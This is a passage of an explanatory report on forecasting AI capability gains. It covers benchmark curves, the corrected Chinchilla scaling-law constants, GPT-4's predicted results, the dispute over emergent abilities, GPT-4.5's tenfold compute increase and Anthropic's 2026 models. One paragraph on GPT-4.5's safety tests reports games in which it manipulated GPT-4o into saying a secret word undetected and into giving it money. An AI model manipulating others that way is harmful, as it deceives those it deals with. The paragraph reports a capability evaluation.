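The slope α is fixed for each benchmark, so the part in square brackets is enough for comparing two gains on the same test.

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Gain in ability × α |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 0.85 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |

Four of these rises need about the same gain in ability, although they range from 2 to 20 percentage points. The rise from 10% to 12% needs only about a quarter of that gain.

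The difference matters for forecasts. If the best score on a benchmark has risen from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every six months will predict 10% after another year and a half, and 16% after three years. If ability keeps rising at the same rate, the scores will instead be 26% and 75%. People who watch only the percentages will see several years of very little progress and then what looks like a sudden jump, even though ability has risen steadily throughout. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, which leaves forecasters little time to notice the mistake.

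The curve has limits as a forecasting tool. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses scores 25% on average, so a score near that level isn't evidence of ability. Faulty problems can keep the best possible score below 100%. A benchmark may also contain a group of problems that all need the same skill, so one new technique can solve them together.

MATH in 2022 may have been such a case. On the table's scale, which allows for the shape of the curve, the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% was 2.6 and the next year's rise to 69.6% was 0.8, so the first was about three times as large. When the forecasters made their predictions in 2021, no published results on MATH came from models that worked through problems step by step and took a majority vote among several answers. The forecasters had seen neither this technique nor the larger model that would use it, so we cannot tell from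 their error how much of the gain came from scale.

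## Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models, and the dispute over abilities that appear suddenly

Benchmark forecasts mix the effect of scale with changes in spending, methods and post-training. Developers can isolate the effect of scale by training a series of small models in the same way, fitting a curve to the results and extending it to a much larger model. This method has predicted loss well across very large increases in compute. It is much less reliable for scores on particular tasks, and researchers disagree about whether some abilities appear too suddenly for any such curve to predict.

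### How much ten times more compute lowers the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. A and B determine how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

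They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives its loss as

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

With ten times the compute, N and D can each rise by a factor of about 3.16, and the loss becomes

L = 1.69 + 0.0564 + 0.1182 ≈ 1.865

Ten times more compute therefore lowers the loss by 3.7%. Most of the loss is E, which no amount of compute removes, and the part above E falls by 29%. A second tenfold increase would lower the loss by another 2.7%.

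A fall of a few per cent in the loss is more significant than it sounds, because the loss is a logarithm and adds up over every token. This fall raises the probability of a typical correct token from 14.4% to 15.5%, which makes an exact passage of 100 tokens about 1,300 times as probable.

Chinchilla also gives a rough idea of how much such a fall in loss can raise a benchmark score. Before 2022, developers put most of their extra compute into larger models, following a scaling law by Kaplan and others. It recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow by the same factor. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Their formula gives Chinchilla a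 loss 2.8% below Gopher's. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exams, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the points in a published graph and fitted the formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Their estimates were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. One of the original team's lead researchers confirmed that the team's software had stopped before it found the best fit. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published formula even less accurate. The published confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

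With the corrected constants, ten times more compute lowers Chinchilla's loss by 2.7% instead of 3.7%. The table shows how much the loss falls for three ways of using the extra compute.

| Use of ten times more compute | Fall in loss, original constants | Fall in loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Ten times the tokens | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| 3.16 times as many of each | 3.7% | 2.7% |

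Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, in line with two of their three methods of estimation. The original constants from the third method imply an ideal ratio of about 70, which makes it look best to put everything into more text, but the corrected constants imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio of 20 holds whichever counts one uses.

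The two fits differ much more in how much room for improvement they leave. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the minimum with the original constants and 0.16 above it with the corrected ones. Under both fits, the next tenfold increase lowers the loss by a few per cent, but neither fit is a reliable guide to how close models are to the lowest possible loss.

### What OpenAI predicted before GPT-4 was finished

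OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions of this kind about GPT-4. The first was for its final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of the training data. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with a constant for the lowest possible loss. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

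A factor of 10,000 is four tenfold increases, so this was a much harder test than predicting the loss after one. The prediction worked partly because OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different scales.

The second prediction was about HumanEval, a benchmark that asks a model to write short Python functions and checks whether they work. Here the small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI did not predict the ordinary score. It used the formula

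−average of log(pass rate) = c × C^(−k)

Here C is the training compute, c and k are positive constants, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Because of the logarithm, an improvement from 0.1% to 1% on a problem counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. The measure therefore shows progress on problems that a small model almost never solves, even though this progress would hardly affect an ordinary score.

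The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only for problems that every model solves at least once in many attempts. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

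These results are impressive, but OpenAI chose what to predict and published the predictions only after it knew the outcomes. It showed the accuracy in graphs without stating the size of the errors. It also left out the hardest problems, on which a sudden jump was most likely. OpenAI gave no advance prediction for the score on the whole benchmark, which rose from 48.1% for GPT-3.5 to 67.0% for GPT-4.

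### What OpenAI could not predict

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find problems on which larger models do worse. The model reads about a bet whose outcome went against the odds and must say whether the person made the right decision. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did better, so extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction.

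GPT-4's exam results also show how uneven the gains from one generation to the next can be. OpenAI reported no advance predictions for any of the exams.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for lawyers (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| LeetCode programming problems, hard (out of 45) | 0 | 3 |
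| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

Post-training does not seem to explain the gains, because the base model did as well as the post-trained one on the multiple-choice questions. But OpenAI disclosed neither the compute nor the training data, so we cannot tell how much of the gains came from scale.

How large the improvement on the bar exam looks also depends on the measure. GPT-4 earned 40% more points than GPT-3.5, which raised the score from about the 10th percentile of human candidates to about the 90th. The gain looks much larger in percentiles because most candidates score between the two models.

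### Abilities that appeared between one model and the next

The idea that some abilities appear suddenly was already well known when OpenAI published these results. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph, the score stays near chance as compute grows, then rises well above chance. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier work. The table gives the training compute of the first model that showed each ability.

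| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering MMLU exam questions | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
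| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last example, a test called Word in Context, is the most relevant to the next tenfold increase. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google then scaled PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, which took about ten times as much compute. The score jumped well above chance without the suggested change, so the developers' explanation was wrong.

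It is one test, however, and Wei and colleagues were looking for jumps, so their list cannot show how often a tenfold increase produces one. AI Impacts' collection of technological jumps had the same limitation. Wei and colleagues also note that even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance on dozens of the more than 200 tasks in BIG-Bench.

Some of the jumps may look abrupt because the models are far apart in compute. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, and models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. The second group used 30 to 50 times as much compute, so the score could have risen gradually in between.

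The amount of compute at which an ability appears can also change. In one set of experiments, training models to follow instructions made those with up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon achieved the same ability in smaller models with a different design. Wei and colleagues expect better data to lower the threshold too.

### Whether the metric creates the jump

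In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A metric that gives no credit for a partly correct answer can make steady improvement look sudden. When they plotted the same models' results with metrics that give partial credit, most of the curves were smooth, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). The 2023 paper did not rule out that some jumps are real.

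Suppose, for example, that an answer has 20 tokens and is correct only if all 20 are. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰. In the table, the error rate per token halves from each row to the next.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12 | 0.004% |
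| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.975 | 19.5 | 60% |

If each row is a model with ten times the compute of the one above, the first model would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test, and the second would get about one answer right. The scores would then rise to 12% and 36%, which would look sudden after so little progress. But the error rate per token would have halved with each model, from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.10. Someone tracking it could have predicted an error rate of 0.05 for the fourth model, and therefore a score of 36%.

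One reply is that people who use a model need the whole answer to be right, as with the insurance claims, where a single wrong step spoils the result. A rise from 1% to 36% can therefore change what people do with a model, even if researchers predicted it. This is consistent with Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who claim that better metrics make the jump predictable, not that it is unimportant.

A more serious objection is that the metric does not explain every case. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether strict scoring hides gradual progress. They pointed out that jumps also occur on many classification tasks, where the model only chooses a label and small errors can't add up over a long answer. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answers. It improved steadily even while the scores stayed near chance, which supports the idea of hidden progress. But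 they could not tell from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise. To predict that, a forecaster would also need to know how the loss relates to the score.

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the metric explanation on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese. They evaluated models at many points during training, using the ordinary score and two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The choice of metric therefore cannot fully explain the sudden improvement on these two benchmarks.

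Such a threshold would help forecasters, because they can predict the loss. But researchers can locate the threshold only after some model has crossed it, so it is of little use for predicting abilities that no model has yet.

Part of the remaining dispute is about the definition of "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing metric but rises smoothly on a finer one. Under either definition, a forecast depends on whether anyone can use smaller models to predict the score that people will care about.

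### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, even though the model only has to pick one of a few options. Schaeffer and several others explained why in 2024. A scaling law describes how the probability of the correct option grows, but the model's answer also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which need not change in any regular way.

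The table gives an invented example for one question. The model's answer is the option with the highest probability, and the rest of the probability goes to the other options and to words that are not options.

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 8% | Right |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | Wrong |
| Large | 40% | 30% | Right |

The probability of the correct option rises predictably, doubling each time, yet the answer goes from right to wrong and back to right. The medium model has learned what kind of word should come next, which makes all the options more likely, but it cannot yet tell the best two apart.

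To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how much probability the model gives each wrong option on every question. Averaging over thousands of questions cancels out some of the erratic changes on single questions, which may be why Krajewski and colleagues could describe accuracy on several popular tests with a simple power law. Averaging does not help if larger models give more probability to the same kind of wrong answer, as they did for a while on Hindsight Neglect.

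### How well the newer methods predict

Recent work has not made task scores generally predictable. In 2025 Lourie and others found that as few as 39% of the tasks they examined scaled reliably. On the remaining tasks, scores may jump, fall as models grow, or fall and then recover. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeat the 39% figure in *Small-Scale Experiments* and add that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it. If the figure holds more widely, an extrapolation for a randomly chosen task is more likely than not to be unreliable.

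Three newer papers report fairly small prediction errors. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) predicts from training compute how often a model solves mathematical problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network trained to continue the accuracy curve of a model still in training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that the best models with a given amount of pretraining compute reach after post-training.

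| Method | What it predicts | Typical error | Increase in compute it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Negative logarithm of the pass rate on school maths problems | About 10% of the value | Up to about 100 times |
| Hu and colleagues | Accuracy on 66 tasks | 2.0 percentage points | Five times, from the first 20% of a training run to its end |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score that 98% of models stay below | Under 2 percentage points in the share of models below the line, on four of six benchmarks | None: later models within the same range of compute |

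Schaeffer and colleagues tested their method on Pythia, a family of eight models whose developers published many intermediate versions. They held back the largest model's result and predicted it from models trained with less compute. The prediction was reliable only if at least one of those models had used about a hundredth or more of the largest model's compute. A 10% error in the logarithm of the pass rate is moderate in practice. If the true pass rate is 13.5%, for example, the prediction would be about 11% or 17%.

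These models are small by current standards. The largest was trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, around a fourteenth of GPT-3's training compute. With one attempt per problem, the fitted curve levels off at a pass rate of about 14%, however much compute a developer adds. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same benchmark, GSM8K, after OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in its training data and prompted it to write out its reasoning. The curve may describe larger models trained exactly like Pythia, but it would not have predicted GPT-4's score.

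Hu and colleagues' method is more accurate, but a developer can use it only after paying for the first fifth of the training run. Some of the scores also barely changed. On MMLU, for example, always guessing the average from earlier models would have given an error of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the new method. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the improvement was much larger, from 6.6 points to 0.5.

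Hu and colleagues also compared their method with the usual one, which predicts accuracy from the loss with an S-shaped curve. Even when they gave the usual method the true final loss instead of a predicted one, its average error was 3.6 percentage points. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in predicting task accuracy from the loss.

The network's uncertainty estimates were well calibrated. Its 80% ranges contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time. The human forecasters of 2021 did much worse, but their problem was harder because they did not know who would train the best model or how.

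Zhang and colleagues come closest to the problem those forecasters faced, because they used older models to predict newer ones. They fitted their curves to thousands of openly available models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, the best scores for a given amount of compute hardly changed. On hard mathematics problems, the best scores kept rising, so improvements in data and training must have contributed. But they tested the curves only on amounts of compute that the older models had already covered. Their results therefore show how much a developer can get out of a familiar amount of compute, but not how the first model trained with more will perform.

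Predictions of the loss also become less reliable the further they extend beyond the models used to fit them. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and predicted the loss of one with 268 million, which takes about 60 times as much compute to train as the largest of the others. The prediction worked only after a thorough search for the best training settings. They could not estimate a reliable law from 16 combinations of settings per model size, but they obtained an accurate one from 256. When they repeated the fit with different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because the estimates of the lowest possible loss varied widely.

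OpenAI's success in predicting over a factor of 10,000 may therefore have depended heavily on careful tuning, and another developer could not count on repeating it. Predicting over a factor of ten is much safer if the developer changes only the scale, because that is within the range that worked for the loss and for Pythia's pass rates. Lourie and colleagues point out that new pretraining data can break the link between loss and ability, and a new post-training method can raise scores without changing the loss. Outsiders would find prediction even harder, because they would need the results of a developer's small training runs.

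## GPT-4.5, a tenfold increase in training compute

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, is the nearest thing to a public test of what ten times more compute does. OpenAI seems to have trained it with about ten times the compute it used for GPT-4. It did not train the model to reason step by step, so the gains owe more to pretraining than those of most later models. But OpenAI changed other things too, and people still disagree about what the result means.

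### Where the tenfold figure comes from

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's training compute when it released the model. The usual source for the tenfold figure is Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access. He wrote that GPT-4.5 "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4" (quoted in Willison, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, 2025). Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several computing clusters (Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*).

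Outside estimates roughly agree with a tenfold increase. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow puts GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, a reported 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens give 2.2 × 10²⁵. For GPT-4.5, a reader commenting on Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) quotes Vladimir Nesov's calculation that if OpenAI used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months at 40% capacity, the total was about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 12 times tmychow's figure for GPT-4. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, guesses at five times the parameters and twice the data, and warns that the error bars are big.

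In the GPT-4.5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2025) says the model improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by "more than 10x", which is a different quantity from training compute. If OpenAI meant efficiency in the usual sense and Karpathy is also right about training compute, GPT-4.5 had the equivalent of more than a hundred times GPT-4's compute, and its gains would look much less impressive. OpenAI may, however, have been loosely describing the larger training run.

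OpenAI changed more than scale for GPT‑4.5. Its *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credits "architecture and optimization innovations" as well as compute and data, and describes new post-training techniques that use data derived from smaller models.

### Reports of disappointing training runs

According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many people assumed that OpenAI would train a much larger and dramatically more capable successor within a couple of years. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI originally intended GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion, to be GPT-5.

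In late 2024, The Information reported that Orion was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was late. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this account, saying that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and that Anthropic had held it back to generate training data for a smaller model and judge that model's answers.

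According to Understanding AI, both explanations could be true. OpenAI was already charging $200 a month for access to its best reasoning model, so a developer with a dramatically better large model would probably have sold it at a high price. That inference is reasonable, but it only rules out a dramatic improvement, since a large model could have improved as much as the trend predicted and still not have been worth selling.

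The Information's comparison also set a high standard, because GPT-4 had used roughly 80 times as much compute as GPT-3. A tenfold increase is only about half a generation, so the gain should have been smaller even if the return to scale had not changed.

None of these expectations came with a number or a probability, so nobody can score them the way they can score forecasts of benchmark results. The late reports did anticipate how people would receive the model. Outlook Business' *GPT-4.5 Launch* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned on launch day that the model "won't crush benchmarks".

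### Large gains in knowledge, small ones in software

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The table combines results from the announcement and the system card.

| Test | Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Facts about people | 28% | 78% | Not given |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
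| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMMU | Questions about images | 69.1% | 74.4% | Not given |
| MMMLU | Exams in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

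The clearest gains were in factual knowledge. OpenAI also reported that the share of invented answers on SimpleQA fell from 61.8% to 37.1%, but this is nearly the same result as the rise in accuracy, because both models answered almost every question, so more correct answers meant fewer wrong ones. The low score of o3-mini suggests that reasoning does little to supply facts a small model never stored.

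GPT-4.5 also gained a lot in science and mathematics for a model without reasoning training, although o3-mini was still far ahead in mathematics. In software, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only seven points. It scored 45% on Aider's coding benchmark, against 23.1% for GPT-4o, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60% without reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly a ninth of Nesov's figure for GPT-4.5, though the true number could be about three times higher or lower.

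Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time, so the advantage was small. In an informal public poll that Karpathy ran, GPT-4o won four rounds out of five. Lambert suspects, without direct evidence, that OpenAI had trained the latest GPT-4o on GPT-4.5's output. If so, the poll partly compared GPT-4.5 with a model trained on its own answers.

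In the system card, OpenAI says GPT-4.5 did worse than its reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Persuasion was an exception. In one game, the model had to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without arousing suspicion. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 24% for deep research, OpenAI's research agent. In another, the model had to persuade GPT-4o to give it money. GPT-4.5 asked for only two or three dollars and received money more often than any other model, but it collected less in total than deep research did. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 and estimated its 50% time horizon at around 30 minutes.

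All these comparisons are with GPT-4o or newer models, whereas the tenfold figure refers to the GPT-4 of March 2023. Scores for that original version are scarce. When Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it could not find the original's scores on three of its benchmarks and used later versions of GPT-4 instead. GPT-4o already included many improvements made since 2023, so OpenAI's figures probably understate how much GPT-4.5 improved on the original GPT-4.

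### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

Many people concluded that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile improvements. Gary Marcus called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". The first version of the system card described it as "not a frontier model", a line that OpenAI soon removed. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed that OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and had seen this as "a big disaster".

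GPT-5 followed in August 2025, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5, and was far better at many tasks. OpenAI reported that it scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, almost double GPT-4.5's score. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. The two gains were similar, but the later one took a much smaller increase in compute.

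Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this could happen. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made scaling up post-training at least as useful as scaling up pretraining by the same factor. Because the post-training budget was so much smaller, tripling it cost much less. In Epoch AI's example, which uses illustrative amounts, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model could match its overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving varies by benchmark.

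Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Post-training a larger model takes more compute and more experiments, suitable training data takes time to design and collect, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. It therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 shows that OpenAI got better value in 2025 from post-training than from more pretraining. That would have been true even if the tenfold increase in pretraining had delivered all the gains the trend predicted. Epoch AI also expected this advantage to be temporary, with post-training growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total cost. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graphs. He reads them as showing that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to raise a score on a mathematics contest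 from 20% to 80%. Developers could afford that increase only because they had started from so little compute.

### The argument that the gain was on trend

tmychow tried to work out what GPT-4.5 should have scored. Meta released eight Llama 3 language models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because they came out so close together, tmychow assumes that they differ mainly in scale and uses them to fit a relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores. Extended to GPT-4.5's estimated compute, the curve predicts scores that the model matched or slightly exceeded.

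This is the best quantitative evidence that the return to scale had held up, but it depends on an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute and on the assumption that OpenAI's models follow a curve fitted to Meta's. tmychow also tried starting from GPT-4 and assuming that training methods become four times as efficient each year, and got very similar results. That makes methods 16 times as efficient over two years, so with ten times the compute, GPT-4.5 would have had the equivalent of 160 times GPT-4's compute. More than half of that increase on a logarithmic scale would have come from better methods, so "on trend" in this version describes the combined effect of compute and methods. A commenter on the post raised the related objection that post-training had improved between the generations, and that its effect is very hard to separate from that of scale without the base models.

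The price of GPT-4.5 made the gain look worse. OpenAI charged $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. Willison had it summarise one long online discussion, which took 154 seconds and cost $2.11. But Lambert points out that GPT-4 cost $30 and $60 when it was new, so GPT-4.5 was only two and a half times as expensive as the model it was scaled up from. The price gap with GPT-4o was so wide because OpenAI had spent two years making its models smaller and cheaper to run. That gap mattered to users choosing between the two models, but it is weak evidence of how ten times more compute affects ability.

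### Toby Ord and his critics

Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, argued in October 2025 that gains from scaling up pretraining had stalled, and several readers challenged him.

Nesov argued in a comment that people had used the wrong baseline. GPT-4.5 was very impressive next to the original GPT-4 and disappointed only beside newer models, some of which had probably already used around four times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 used three times as much compute as those models, so Nesov concluded that people had learned only that a threefold increase is not very impressive.

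Ord replied that better post-training had improved the original GPT-4, which left two possibilities for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI gave it the same treatment, ten times the compute added little further improvement. If OpenAI did not, it must have thought its most expensive model was not worth the effort. The system card lends some support to the first possibility, because it says OpenAI combined new techniques with post-training methods similar to those for GPT-4o. The second inference is weaker. Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training a very large model is slow and a smaller one offered a quicker return, and a company would make the same decision for those reasons even if it thought highly of the large model.

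A commenter named Peter asked for an objective benchmark on which GPT-4.5 was off trend, and said it had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench. He gave no source, and the figure is weak evidence for his view even if it is correct. GPT-4 would have scored about 4%, and GPT-4o, which tmychow believes was several times smaller than GPT-4, had already reached 30.7%, so about four fifths of the improvement came before GPT-4.5.

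Ord expects loss to keep falling as the scaling law predicts (by about 2% for ten times GPT-4's compute, on the original Chinchilla formula) while the practical benefit shrinks. He gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes, which would keep getting better at predicting text without becoming any more useful. He argues that models at GPT-4's level have already been trained on most books, so adding more Reddit comments makes little difference. This is possible, but GPT-4.5's large gains in factual knowledge are evidence against a strong version of the argument, since the larger model had clearly learned some useful information.

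Both sides also relied on impressions. Ord remembers people "losing their minds" over GPT-4 and saw nothing like that for GPT-4.5. Karpathy remembers a hackathon where people struggled to find convincing examples of GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5. He felt the same way about GPT-4.5, finding everything a little better in ways that were hard to point to. If his memory is representative, the steps to GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 felt similar to people who tested the models closely. Another critic, Sharmake, attributed the disappointment to the size of the increase in compute, which was 10 or 15 times when people had become used to hundredfold increases between generations.

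### How much one model can show

The return to scale cannot be calculated from this case, even roughly. Suppose that GPT-4.5 was 12 points better than the original GPT-4 on some index of ability. If the whole gain came from ten times more compute, the return is 12 points per tenfold increase. But if training had also become four times as efficient and better post-training had added three points, the other nine points came from a fortyfold increase in effective compute, a return of 5.6 points per tenfold increase. Both explanations fit the same scores, so a forecaster could cite GPT-4.5 as support for either modest gains from the next tenfold increase or gains twice as large.

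The eight tests in the table also measure the result of a single training run, so one mistake in that run, such as a poorly chosen mix of data, would lower every score.

GPT-4.5 was a modest gain for the time it took. It arrived almost two years after GPT-4, and by then smaller reasoning models were well ahead of it in mathematics and some kinds of programming. Its consequences were also modest. Some people liked its writing, and it was the better choice for factual questions, but OpenAI was ready to withdraw it within weeks, which suggests that few customers found it indispensable.

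The evidence is weaker on whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as its increase in compute would predict. None of the published results looks like a sudden new ability, and OpenAI wrote that the model introduced no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with its reasoning models. That makes a sharp upward break from the trend unlikely, but GPT-4.5 could have been on the trend or somewhat below it. Settling this would require giving the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 the same post-training and running both on the same tests, and only OpenAI has those models.

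## The larger base models of 2026 and their published loss figures

Outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.5 was on trend, partly because OpenAI had published no loss for its base model. In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic released its own twelve days later. By then Anthropic had a new line of larger models. Pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than in the three years before, but how much of the improvement came from compute is far less clear.

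### Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's trend

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #162*, a leak shortly before the release had revealed a new model larger than Opus, which had been the company's largest line until then.

Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal benchmarks, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives two scores read from Anthropic's graph: about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and about 161 for Mythos. Anthropic's models had previously taken about six months to gain eight points, but this gain took two months.

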